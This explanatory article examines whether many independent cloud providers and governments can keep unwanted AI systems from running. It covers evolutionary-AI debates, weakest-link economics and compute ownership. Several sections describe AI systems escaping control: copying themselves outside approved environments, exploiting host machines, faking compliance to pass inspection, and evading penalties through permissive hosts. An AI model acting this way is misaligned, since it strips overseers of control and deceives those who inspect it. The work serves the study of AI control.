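# The weakest-link problem in human control of AI deployment: many cloud providers, many governments

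## The claim that people decide which AI systems run, and the objection to it

The weakest-link problem in human control of AI deployment arises because many companies and governments can each decide whether to give an AI system the computers it needs. If nearly all of them refuse a system and one accepts it, the system may run anyway. The problem originated in a dispute among philosophers, biologists and AI researchers over whether AI systems could evolve, in Darwin's sense, until people no longer control them. Some of them think this unlikely, because people choose which systems to build, copy and switch on. But many firms and states make these choices, and they compete with one another and often want different things.

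### What it takes to run an AI system

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can copy it. To run the model, someone has to load the file onto suitable chips, supply electricity and cooling, connect the machines to a network and keep paying for all of it. Many who deploy AI own none of this equipment and rent it through an account with a cloud provider. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) classify how open AI systems are by breaking them into components, and they list compute and model weights separately, along with data, source code, operational control and several others. The separation matters for control because a person can have the weights but no hardware to run them on.

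Compute means the processing power, mainly specialised AI chips in data centres, that people use to train and run AI systems. A workload is a computing job that a customer asks a provider to run, such as a model that answers users' questions or an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own). A gatekeeper is anyone whose refusal can deny an AI system compute, such as a cloud provider, a hosting firm, a chip supplier or a government. A holdout is a gatekeeper that accepts a workload the others refuse.

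Several parties can deny an AI system what it needs to run. A developer can keep the weights private. A chip maker can decline a sale, or a government can forbid the export. A data-centre owner can withhold space and power, and a cloud provider can close a customer's account.

The developer's refusal stops mattering once the weights are public. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes open-weight models, which anyone can download, as "outside centralized control" by design. Blaze Media reported that, of the two open models OpenAI released in August 2025, the larger could run on a single high-end graphics chip and the smaller on a high-end laptop. The last party who could have prevented someone from running a model like that was whoever sold them the machine. But running a thousand agents around the clock takes far more hardware, usually in a data centre, so a provider's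 refusal can still matter.

### Why evolution came into it

Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will favour selfish AI systems. He starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Selection operates wherever all three hold, with or without DNA. AI development meets them easily, because many different agents exist, developers build new ones out of old ones, and rival firms imitate whatever succeeds.

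In this argument, "selfish" describes behaviour that spreads a system at others' expense and implies no conscious motive. To see why such behaviour would win, suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent has all the first one's options and a few more, so it does better wherever undetected law-breaking is an advantage, and its design spreads. An agent that is hard to switch off will likewise outlast one that is easy to switch off. On this view, careful developers don't change the outcome much, because others will build less altruistic agents that outcompete the altruistic ones. Hendrycks does say that "unprecedented global and economic coordination" could stop the process.

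### The breeding analogy

The core of the reply by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich in *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025) is that dogs satisfy Lewontin's conditions too, and most of them are friendly. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, so selection favoured meekness. Boudry and Friederich argue that selfishness tends to come from blind selection, where no intelligent chooser sets the criteria.

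Boudry and Friederich distinguish blind selection from breeding by who controls reproduction. An animal population is domestic if people decide which individuals reproduce, and feral if it has escaped that control. House cats are only partly domestic by this test, since most choose their own mates. Today's AI systems are domestic because people decide which ones to build and release. People chose to develop GPT-5, for example; it did not arise from GPT-4 competing and reproducing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich add that commercial competition need not end this control, because aviation and nuclear power both grew safer under competition as customers, regulators and liability law pushed for safety. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than either because it is more opaque and has far more uses.

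They also caution that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army that selects its AI systems for lethality is breeding them, just as some people breed dangerous dogs. They agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do, blind selection could take hold and the danger would be grave. They cannot rule out that a rogue actor sets this up on purpose or that somebody releases such a system by mistake.

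Not all biologists accept this test. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, argue that domestic species emerged from a wider range of interactions than human control, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic from other populations. This makes the history of dogs a less reliable guide. It weakens the argument about AI less, because that argument requires only that people control the copying, whatever that control is called.

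### A demand for "absolute and complete" control

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. Their abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and control erodes. Boudry and Friederich make the same distinction in other terms, but the two groups disagree about how good the control has to be. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the main recommendation is that AI reproduction must remain under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete".

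The three researchers are this strict because they expect any imperfect control on AI replication to favour whichever systems get around it, just as a pesticide that kills most insects leaves the resistant ones to breed. They also think the comparison with livestock is misleading. Farmers selected for traits such as milk or coat colour, which have no bearing on who controls the animal, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which a system would need to deceive people and escape. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers with the example of chess programs, which now far outplay any grandmaster and are no harder to control than they used to be. The example is fair but limited, because a chess program cannot rent a server.

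The demand for centralisation has a precursor in robotics. *Robot Evolution* proposes confining the making of robot offspring to one or a few reproduction centres, where staff could count the robots, test them and stop the process with a kill switch. The idea is at least practical for robots, because making them requires a factory. Software needs only a machine with enough memory and processing power, so centralising its reproduction would require control of every such machine.

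In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues object that the breeding analogy "largely presumes centralized control over replication and variation". Where weights are open, copying is easy, and users, hobbyists and competitors all do some of the selecting. Boudry replies that selection is still human when many people do it. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, produced domestic crops and breeds without a central programme. If anything, he argues, such variety makes it less likely that all AI systems converge on one selfish type. And if a criminal tunes a model for crime, the harm comes from a human purpose, as with a cigarette designed to be addictive.

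This works fairly well as a reply to Hendrycks, but it does not help with exclusion. A village whose breeders all dislike vicious dogs cannot stop a breeder in the next valley from keeping them, and the more breeders there are, the more likely it is that one of them will. Boudry defends the claim that, for every running AI system, some person allowed it to run. That is close to true for now, but it doesn't imply that people can keep a given system from running if they want to. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), a commentary on the PNAS paper, touches on this gap in passing when it describes domesticated AI as serving humanity "or, at least, whoever owns the machine".

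### The letters of July 2026

Boudry sent PNAS a condensed version of his essay, which the journal published in July 2026 as "Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat". He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but said the three researchers had overstated how close it is.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answered first with the precautionary principle, arguing that lack of certainty is no reason to wait when the possible harm includes the collapse of society. They then argued that control could fail even if humans act as breeders. Evaluators can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare catastrophic failures, and deception gives a system leverage over the people in charge of it. They also cited experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without an explicit prompt, and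 others in which models exploited weaknesses in host machines to make unauthorised copies. These experiments show that self-replication, one ingredient of evolution in the wild, already exists, though the paper acknowledges they don't show that such evolution has begun.

The two sides ended up closer on policy than the titles suggest. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. In the earlier essay, he had already called it plausible that such a release is bound to happen at some point, through accident or malice, though he expects it to lead to a long arms race, as with computer viruses, and not to catastrophe. In a second letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for limits that an auditor could check, including "no autonomous cloud acquisition", meaning that an agent may not obtain its own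 servers, and no unsupervised self-deployment. These rules are sensible, but neither Rana and Singh nor Müller and colleagues explain in their letters who would enforce them against a provider that ignored them.

### The objection in numbered form

The weakest-link objection takes up the question of that provider. It runs as follows.

1. Many gatekeepers share control over which AI systems run and reproduce, and each decides independently.
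2. A customer whom one gatekeeper refuses can offer the same workload to the next.
3. One acceptance is enough for the workload to run.
4. Therefore, human control over AI systems is only as firm as the most permissive gatekeeper.

The three premises are factual claims, and evidence could show any of them to be false or only partly true. To assess independence, researchers can count the gatekeepers and check whom they depend on. A hundred cloud companies that buy chips from one supplier, on the same conditions, are not a hundred independent decision-makers. Researchers can test whether refused customers move on by tracking some of them to see whether they reappear elsewhere, how soon and at what cost. Whether one willing provider is enough depends on the size of the job. A provider with a few hundred chips can run an agent, and perhaps many, but it cannot host a service for a hundred million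 users.

The conclusion leaves open whether a permissive gatekeeper exists. To show that unwanted systems will run, the objection also needs the premise that somebody with enough compute will agree to run them. That is also a factual question, and the answer depends on what a host stands to gain or lose.

The word "firm" is harder to define. If the worry is one system that could do enormous damage from a single data centre, one party willing to run it defeats everyone else's refusal. If people are instead worried about how widespread unwanted systems become, a control that stops nearly all of them achieves a lot, unless Müller and colleagues are right that the survivors will be the ones best at evading it. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) describes a case that complicates both views. A coding agent has permission to copy itself inside an approved environment, and a small fraction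 of the copies start copying themselves outside it. Monitors remove these strays so quickly that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, so every line of strays dies out. But the expected number of strays can grow without limit if the approved population keeps expanding and producing new ones.

The objection concerns hosts that agree to run an AI system. A system that breaks into someone's servers gets compute without the host's agreement, so persuading providers to refuse customers would not stop it.

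### What "unwanted" can mean

An AI workload can be unwanted in at least three senses, and gatekeepers will agree more about some than others. It may be illegal, which depends on the country where the host operates. It may be lawful but judged dangerous by a developer, an evaluator or a government. Or it may have no owner who is accountable for what it does.

Gatekeepers can disagree fundamentally about whether a dangerous system should run. In Boudry and Friederich's military example, the army that built the system wants it, though the army it targets does not. A government that hosts such a system isn't being careless, and it would be odd to call it the weak link when it never agreed to help block the system. The weakest-link picture fits best where the gatekeepers share an aim and one of them fails at it or betrays it for gain.

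Agreement seems most likely about systems without an accountable owner, which are also closest to what Boudry and Friederich call feral. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) argues that even hostile states have no use for AI that pursues its own ends regardless of what its makers want. But a hosting company may not act on a state's long-run interest when it has a paying customer and no particular reason to ask who is behind the account.

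## How much one willing host can undo

Economists encountered the weakest-link structure while studying public goods, which are benefits such as flood protection that reach people whether or not they helped to pay. They had usually assumed that individual contributions add up. If residents fill sandbags for a common pile, for example, the total matters, and each resident is tempted to leave the work to the others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can also combine in other ways. If every landowner on a coast builds the sea wall in front of their own land, water comes over the lowest stretch, so everyone's protection equals the smallest contribution. Hirshleifer called this the weakest-link rule. In a race to find a vaccine, only the largest contribution may matter, which Hirshleifer called the best-shot rule.

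Keeping an AI system off every computer requires every gatekeeper to refuse it. If a hundred refuse and one accepts, the system can still run, just as it could if all hundred and one accepted. This is a weakest-link problem because the most permissive gatekeeper determines the outcome. A customer who wants to run the system has a best-shot problem, since one acceptance is enough.

### Why the last host is the hardest to persuade

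Hirshleifer's result for the weakest-link rule, where the smallest contribution sets the level of a public good, was encouraging. He showed that people under-provide the good much less under this rule than when contributions are added up, and that they under-provide it most when only the largest contribution counts (best-shot). A landowner who builds half a wall gets half a wall's protection, however high the neighbours build, and so gains nothing by free-riding on them. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute in turn under each of the three rules, and the results strongly confirmed these predictions.

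Suppose, for illustration, that turning a customer away costs a host $1 million in profit, and that the customer's system will do that host $3 million of harm if it runs anywhere. If all the other hosts refuse, this one should too, because it gives up $1 million to avoid losing $3 million. If another host has already accepted, the harm will come anyway, and refusing only loses the $1 million. Each host therefore wants to do what the others do, and universal refusal is stable once they reach it.

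The sea wall comparison leaves out the payment a host gets for accepting. A landowner who skimps only saves the price of some stone, but the customer will pay a host more as the alternatives disappear. If the offer to the last host rises to $5 million, accepting is the better deal, even though that host knows its refusal would have kept the system off every machine. Most of the harm may also fall on other people, which makes accepting even easier.

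*Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, 2010) analyses this premium in a different market. In its model, two havens compete for foreign capital. Some investors are loyal to one haven, others go wherever the fee is lower, and the rest keep their money at home. If one haven closes, the other has no competitor and can raise its fee to the level of the tax its clients are avoiding. If each haven has 20% of the capital as loyal clients and another 30% goes to the cheaper one, then by the paper's formulas each haven earns the equivalent of the full fee on 20% of the capital while both are open, and the remaining haven earns the full fee on 50% after the other closes. A government that buys out the havens one at a time has to pay 20 units for the first and 50 for the second. A joint offer, which pays both or neither, costs 40.

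Under Elsayyad and Konrad's assumptions, paying hosts to close one at a time always costs the government more than it would gain by closing both, and closing only one leaves it worse off than closing none. This is a problem for any campaign that recruits hosts one at a time, because each new refusal makes the remaining holdouts' business more valuable. But Elsayyad and Konrad modelled payments and left out threats, mainly for simplicity. Sanctions could change the result, since the last holdout is also the easiest to single out.

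### What happens in groups that want to cooperate

Weakest-link groups can fail even when nobody offers a bribe. The best-known evidence comes from experiments reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990). *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design. Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking to one another, and after every round the experimenters announced the lowest choice. A student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each student therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

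The large groups collapsed even though every student preferred the outcome in which all of them chose an effort of 7, and none could gain by undercutting a group that had settled there. Their first choices were scattered, and by the tenth round 72% were choosing the lowest effort. The students seem to have understood the game, because when the experimenters made effort free, 96% reached 7 by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% dropped to 1 within five rounds.

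Pairs facing the same payoffs behaved very differently. In pairs that stayed together, 90% of the students reached the highest effort within seven rounds, but when partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend. So small numbers helped, but keeping the same partner seems to have mattered too.

The payoffs may explain why larger groups did so much worse. For a student deciding between 7 and 1, 7 is the better choice only if the chance that everyone else also picks 7 is above one half. In a pair, that means being more than 50% confident in one person. In a group of sixteen, it means being more than about 95.5% confident in each of the other fifteen, if they choose independently. A host deciding whether to refuse a customer and lose the revenue has the same worry about its competitors, and it knows less about what they have done.

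Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2016) later found a remedy in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*. When players could choose whom they interacted with, groups reached the fully efficient outcome. In the working-paper version, Riedl and colleagues attributed this to high performers shutting out low performers in early rounds, after which the low performers learned to perform well. Letting players choose worked in both medium-sized and large groups.

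Exclusion is only a partial remedy in AI hosting. In a weakest-link game, an excluded player can no longer lower the others' minimum, but a hosting company that other companies shun still has its chips and can run the system. To work, exclusion would have to deprive the company of something it needs, such as new hardware from a supplier that all hosts share.

### The most favourable judgement decides

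Some hosts will accept a dangerous system in good faith because they misjudge it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks it will do more good than harm and goes ahead, and the temperature drops for everybody.

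"The Unilateralist's Curse" presents a model in which every decision-maker cares only about the common good and estimates the value of an action with its own random error. If p is the chance that one decision-maker mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of N makes the mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the true value lies one standard deviation of the error below zero. Then p is about 16%, and the chance of a wrong go-ahead is about 50% with four decision-makers and 97% with twenty. This can happen even when the average estimate is quite accurate, because the most favourable estimate determines whether the action goes ahead. Hosts that separately review the same AI agent are in this position.

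Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents in this situation pool their evidence, take a vote, or each set a higher bar before acting. In one version of the model with four agents, each should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a later commentary, stresses that agents who allow for their own fallibility in this way are not subject to the curse as people usually describe it. That is correct, but it helps only with hosts that want to get the answer right. It doesn't stop a host that accepts for the money, because that decision doesn't result from an error.

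Deferring to the law doesn't always help either. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if every agent follows its own country's law, the problem reappears between countries, and the country with the most favourable view of the action decides whether it happens. They also discuss the objection that lone dissenters have sometimes been right, as Daniel Ellsberg arguably was when he leaked the Pentagon Papers. A holdout could likewise be hosting a harmless system that everyone else has misjudged.

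### The arithmetic of refusal

Let the refusal rate r be the chance that any one gatekeeper turns a particular system away. If N gatekeepers decide independently, the chance that all of them refuse is r to the power N, which falls quickly as N grows.

| Refusal rate | Chance that all 10 refuse | Chance that all 100 refuse | Chance that all 200 refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
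| 99% | 90% | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 82% |

If each of a hundred gatekeepers independently has a 99% chance of refusing, the system still has a 63% chance of finding a host. The next section covers the actual number of providers, but any plausible count falls well to the right of the first column.

The table's figures apply to a customer who asks every host. At a 99% refusal rate, a customer who tries twenty hosts at random has an 18% chance of success, and each application takes effort and risks attracting attention. A host that advertises its tolerance removes the need to search. The table also uses the same refusal rate for every host, which, for a given average, overstates the chance that all of them refuse. If 99 hosts refuse 99.9% of the time and one refuses half the time, the average refusal rate is 99.4%. If all hundred refused at that rate, the chance of total refusal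 would be 55%. The actual chance is 45%, and it falls to zero if the most lenient host accepts everybody.

Whether the hosts decide independently matters more than either of these. If all hundred hosts follow one law, or one chip supplier's conditions, and that rule has a 99% chance of covering the system, then the chance that they all refuse is 99%. It would be the same for a thousand hosts. If the hosts are instead divided among five suppliers that decide separately, the chance is 95%. The exponent in the formula should therefore be the number of separate decisions, not the number of companies.

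When a shared rule fails, every host accepts the system at once, a drawback that the chance of total refusal doesn't reflect. Such failures almost never happen, whereas hosts that decide independently often let the system in, though usually only one or two accept it at a time. On average, one host in a hundred accepts under either arrangement. The shared rule is clearly better for a system that could do terrible damage from one data centre. If the concern is how much of the world's compute unwanted systems occupy, the shared rule is no better on average and its worst case is much worse.

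### From "anywhere" to "how much"

The refusal arithmetic shows only whether the system can run anywhere. How much of it can run depends on the holdouts' capacity share, the fraction of the world's usable AI compute they control, rather than on how many holdouts there are. Because these shares add up, Hirshleifer's sum applies here rather than his minimum.

An unwanted system can be very likely to find a host even when the willing hosts have little compute. For example, say ten large providers hold 90% of the world's AI compute and ninety small ones split the rest equally. The large providers refuse the system 99.9% of the time and the small ones 95% of the time. The chance that all hundred refuse is only 1%, so the system will almost certainly find a host. But the providers willing to host it have, on average, only 0.6% of the compute, so control is fairly tight by that measure even though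 it fails to keep the system from being hosted.

Many real cases lie between the two. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, studied "weaker-link" goods, where contributions above the minimum still add some benefit. Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule is the extreme case, in which they add none. AI hosting seems to follow the weaker-link pattern for many harms. A fraud operation that runs on one small host does some damage, but it would do more on ten large ones.

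A small share of capacity is only partly reassuring, though. Total capacity keeps growing, so a constant 0.6% provides more processing power every year, and developers keep finding ways to run the same model on less hardware. Holdouts can also spend the premium they charge on more chips. The share hardly matters if a job fits on a few machines.

### When penalties favour compliance

The discussion so far has treated the unwanted system as fixed, with hosts either accepting or refusing it. Hendrycks and Müller and colleagues worried about a population that changes in response to the refusals. Lo and Zhao (2026) model such a population in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, and one part of their paper deals with human control. They count AI systems in "instances", each a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A large model counts as many instances,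 so population size in their model measures compute in use and corresponds well to capacity share.

In a normal cycle of training and deployment, an instance that devotes everything to its own replication finances m new ones. People inspect the instances and penalise those they judge to be serving only themselves, for example by withholding compute. The penalty π is the fraction of new instances that this prevents. Inspectors misjudge a fraction ε of cases in each direction. Lo and Zhao then compare four inherited types:

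- Self-directed instances put everything into replication and take the penalty whenever inspectors catch them.
- Compliant instances spend a fraction c of their resources on a service to people.
- Display instances spend a fraction d on looking compliant, and otherwise serve themselves.
- Escape instances spend a fraction k on replicating outside the channels that people control.

The type with the highest growth factor, meaning the number of new instances per existing instance in each cycle, eventually dominates. In their example, Lo and Zhao set c to 0.10, d to 0.15, k to 0.20 and the error rate ε to 0.10. The last three columns show growth as a multiple of m.

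| Type | Growth factor | π = 0.1 | π = 0.3 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | m[1 − (1 − ε)π] | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
| Compliant | m(1 − c)(1 − επ) | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Display | m(1 − d) | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape | m(1 − k) | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

With a penalty of 0.1, instances still benefit from being selfish. At 0.3, compliance grows fastest. At 0.9, display is the most successful strategy, because inspectors sometimes penalise compliant instances by mistake, and when the penalty is severe, instances lose more from those mistakes than from putting on a show.

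The penalty π is useful only between two bounds. Compliance outgrows self-direction only if π exceeds c / (1 − 2ε + cε), which is 0.10 / 0.81, or about 0.123. Compliance outgrows both display and escape only if π stays below (min(d, k) − c) / (ε(1 − c)), which is 0.05 / 0.09, or about 0.556. Here min(d, k) is the smaller of the burdens that display and escape impose. A refusal regime that stops 90% of replication by suspect systems is therefore too harsh in this example, even when no host holds out.

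Holdouts lower k, the cost of escape, because a willing host gives a system somewhere to run outside the channels that the other gatekeepers control. A person at that host still decides to let it run. Suppose holdouts cut k from 0.20 to 0.11 and nothing else changes. The upper bound then falls to 0.01 / 0.09, or about 0.111, which is below the lower bound of 0.123, so no penalty, mild or severe, makes compliance the fastest-growing type.

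As the escape cost falls from 0.20 to 0.15, nothing changes, because display still costs less than escape. Below 0.15 the range narrows. It runs from 0.123 to 0.333 at an escape cost of 0.13, and closes at about 0.111. The first few holdouts might therefore have no effect on which behaviour wins, and a few more might make control useless. A lone holdout that charges a high premium keeps the escape cost high, while competition among several holdouts lowers it.

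Better inspection can compensate for some of this. If the error rate falls from 10% to 5% while escape costs 0.11, penalties between about 0.11 and 0.22 favour compliance again, because good systems are wrongly refused less often. If escape costs less than compliance, more accurate inspection does not help. None of these figures is an empirical estimate. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, and nobody has measured what it costs an AI system to move to a permissive host. The model also gives escape the same cost at any scale, although a growing population of escaped systems would presumably fill the lowest-cost hosts first.

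### Who keeps paying for the checks

Lo and Zhao use another part of their model to ask whether the people who inspect AI systems would last, since inspection costs money. Some people check how an AI system has behaved before they help it recover from a failure, and others help any system. The checkers bear the burden of checking, but everyone benefits from well-behaved AI. If both groups benefit equally, the checkers reproduce more slowly and their share of the population falls towards zero. AI systems that serve people then lose the advantage that the checkers gave them. The checkers can survive if they keep some of the benefit for themselves, but only if there are enough of them to begin with and AI affects human welfare enough.

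Lo and Zhao's model seems to contradict Hirshleifer, who found little free-riding when each link can spoil the whole chain. The results differ because AI systems in the model face the average accuracy of everyone who might help them, so one person's checking barely changes anything and people are tempted to leave the work to others. Taken literally, the process would also take many human generations. It might run much faster among companies, where a host that skips the checks can charge less and take customers from one that doesn't, but Lo and Zhao did not model companies.

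### One copy, many copies, or a growing population

The weakest-link argument shows that one copy of an unwanted system can survive if the customer can reach a willing host with a large enough machine.

Whether many copies run depends on the holdouts' share of computing capacity and on how much compute each copy takes. A single holdout could run far more copies if it is a large country than if it is a small hosting firm.

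In Lo and Zhao's model, an escaped population grows only if m(1 − k) is greater than 1. Before the escape cost is deducted, each instance would have to finance more than 1.25 new ones per cycle if that cost is 0.20, or more than about 1.12 if it is 0.11. An escaped population can therefore shrink even when it does better than the other three types. If m is 1.1, the penalty is 0.3 and the escape cost is 0.11, all four types shrink, and escaped systems shrink the slowest, by 2% a cycle. The stray copies that Cadotte described die out for a similar reason.

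Bostrom and colleagues cite the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which many people in the nineteenth century could have carried out. In 1859 one of them, a grazier named Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The rabbits could feed themselves, so they needed nobody else's permission to spread. An AI system on a holdout's servers needs more machines for every additional copy, and somebody has to buy them. To spread as the rabbits did, the system would have to earn that money itself and find hosts that could keep adding chips.

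## Who the gatekeepers are, what they gain from refusing and which laws bind them

A few companies own most of the world's AI chips, which makes it easier to limit how much compute an unwanted system gets. But hundreds of smaller companies also rent out chips, and any of them might run a copy of the system.

### Who owns the chips

The top of the supply chain has the fewest decision-makers. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide the memory and lithography machines those factories need. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, also depends on a few buyers. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Nvidia has disclosed that its top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Chip makers are upstream suppliers, firms that many gatekeepers depend on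 and that can impose conditions on all of them.

Hyperscalers are the few very large cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Outside customers cannot rent all of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, Meta has no cloud division, and Google needs many of its chips for its own models and products. The other 29% belongs to smaller clouds, Chinese companies, AI developers and other buyers. These figures exclude chips smuggled into China.

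Neoclouds are smaller companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (2025), a ranking of firms that rent out graphics chips (GPUs), put the number of such firms at 209 in November 2025, up from 124 in October 2024, though some of the increase may come from SemiAnalysis finding firms that already existed. Haranas (2026), in *AWS, Google, Oracle, Microsoft Top Gartner’s Cloud AI Infrastructure List For 2026*, reports that the research firm Gartner included only 17 in its list of leading providers, but even these are based in several countries, with Alibaba and Tencent in China and OVHcloud in France.

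The growing number of hosts weakens control because it makes it less likely that all of them will refuse a customer. If each host had an independent 99% chance of refusing, 124 hosts would all refuse 29% of the time, but 209 hosts would do so only 12% of the time. The hyperscalers' growing share strengthens control, since five companies can now deny a customer more of the world's compute than they could in 2024.

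If the five hyperscalers all refused a customer, the remaining 29% of the world's AI compute would still come to more than four million H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The world had more than 15 million of these by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

### Countries, landlords and spare chips

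Governments are gatekeepers too. In a 2025 census, University of Oxford researchers counted the cloud regions, or clusters of large, linked data centres, of nine leading American, Chinese and European providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips. Those 132 were in 33 countries, with 26 in the United States, 22 in China and 27 in the European Union. Nine of the countries had only chips suited to running models, not training them. The census left out smaller local clouds, so 33 is a minimum. Six large providers opened 15 new regions in 2025, including Microsoft sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Chile, up from eight the year before, according to S&P Global (2026).

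However, the thirty-three countries' decisions are not all independent. A Microsoft data centre in Malaysia is subject to Malaysian law, and Microsoft is also subject to American law, so either government could order the company to turn a customer away. A locally owned cloud provider in Malaysia has to obey only the Malaysian government, unless it depends on a foreign supplier.

Many neoclouds rent their buildings. Measured AI's *Neoclouds*, a newsletter article, names eight landlords that own the sites and the power connections, most of them former bitcoin miners. By comparison, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) mentions a SemiAnalysis model that tracks more than 6,000 data centres worldwide. A landlord can evict a neocloud but rarely has reason to know who the neocloud's customers are.

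Marketplaces such as Akash, Aethir and Render pool spare chips from owners in 90 or more countries, according to Delphi Digital, which writes for cryptocurrency investors. That is nearly three times as many countries as in the Oxford census. Software matches jobs to machines automatically, so a chip's owner may never decide whether to accept a particular customer. This casts doubt on Boudry's claim that some person allowed every running AI system to run, because the owner has only agreed to rent out a chip, which is a much weaker kind of permission.

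Network operators and payment firms can also refuse service. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, while two companies, Visa and Mastercard, handle most card payments outside China. A network operator can disconnect a host, and a payment firm can stop processing its payments, but neither can normally see which AI model a customer is running. They are therefore better able to put pressure on a host than to single out one workload.

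### How little hardware one copy needs

Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but the finished model can run on only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen can hold the weights, and two standard servers with eight GPUs each leave some memory for running the model. Newer GPUs have more memory, so fewer are needed.

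Measured AI puts the May 2026 price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract at about $2.65 an hour, so sixteen would cost roughly $370,000 a year. That is a lot for a hobbyist but not for a company or a successful criminal group. One copy of the model can also serve many users or run many agents at once.

Sixteen chips are about a millionth of the world's AI compute, which totals 15 million H100-equivalents. In the earlier example of a hundred hosts, the willing ones together had on average 0.6% of the compute, or 90,000 H100-equivalents. That is enough to run more than 5,600 copies of a model that runs on sixteen chips, but far too little to compete with the services of the large AI companies. A single small host would have only a fraction of it.

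Barnett concludes that governments would find it much easier to prevent the training of dangerous models than to control every machine that could run one. The difference between training and running also gives hosts the most power over the customers with the largest jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, according to Epoch AI, so a refusal by their main providers would hurt them badly. Someone who owns sixteen chips needs no host's permission. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that provider records do not cover privately owned machines, so they would not reveal this person either.

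*Beyond Training* (2026) cites Alexander, who argues that capable open-weight models make control through cloud chokepoints partly obsolete, and Gomes, who argues that restricting open models without also governing hardware only moves the risk. The chokepoints are only partly obsolete because, although someone who wants a few copies of a model can run them on private hardware, running a hundred thousand would require buying and powering something like a hyperscaler's data centre, and a chip supplier would have to agree to supply the chips.

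### What a host gains or loses by refusing

How much revenue a host loses by refusing a customer depends on whether anyone else wants the chips. The rent on an H100 rose about 36% between May 2025 and May 2026, according to Measured AI, which suggests that capable chips seldom stood idle. In such a market, a host that turns a customer away loses only the difference between that customer's offer and the next one's, whereas in a glut it would lose the whole rent. Refusal is therefore unusually cheap at the moment, and hosts may become less selective if supply catches up with demand.

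Reputation probably matters most to the largest hosts, which serve governments, banks and hospitals and have more to lose than the profit on one account. A small host with a few anonymous customers may have little reputation to protect, and could advertise that it asks no questions.

A host has a reason to refuse if a court or regulator would hold it liable. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that compute providers already have legal duties to report child sexual abuse material. Responsibility for an AI agent that causes harm is much less settled, because the customer, the developer and the host could each blame the others.

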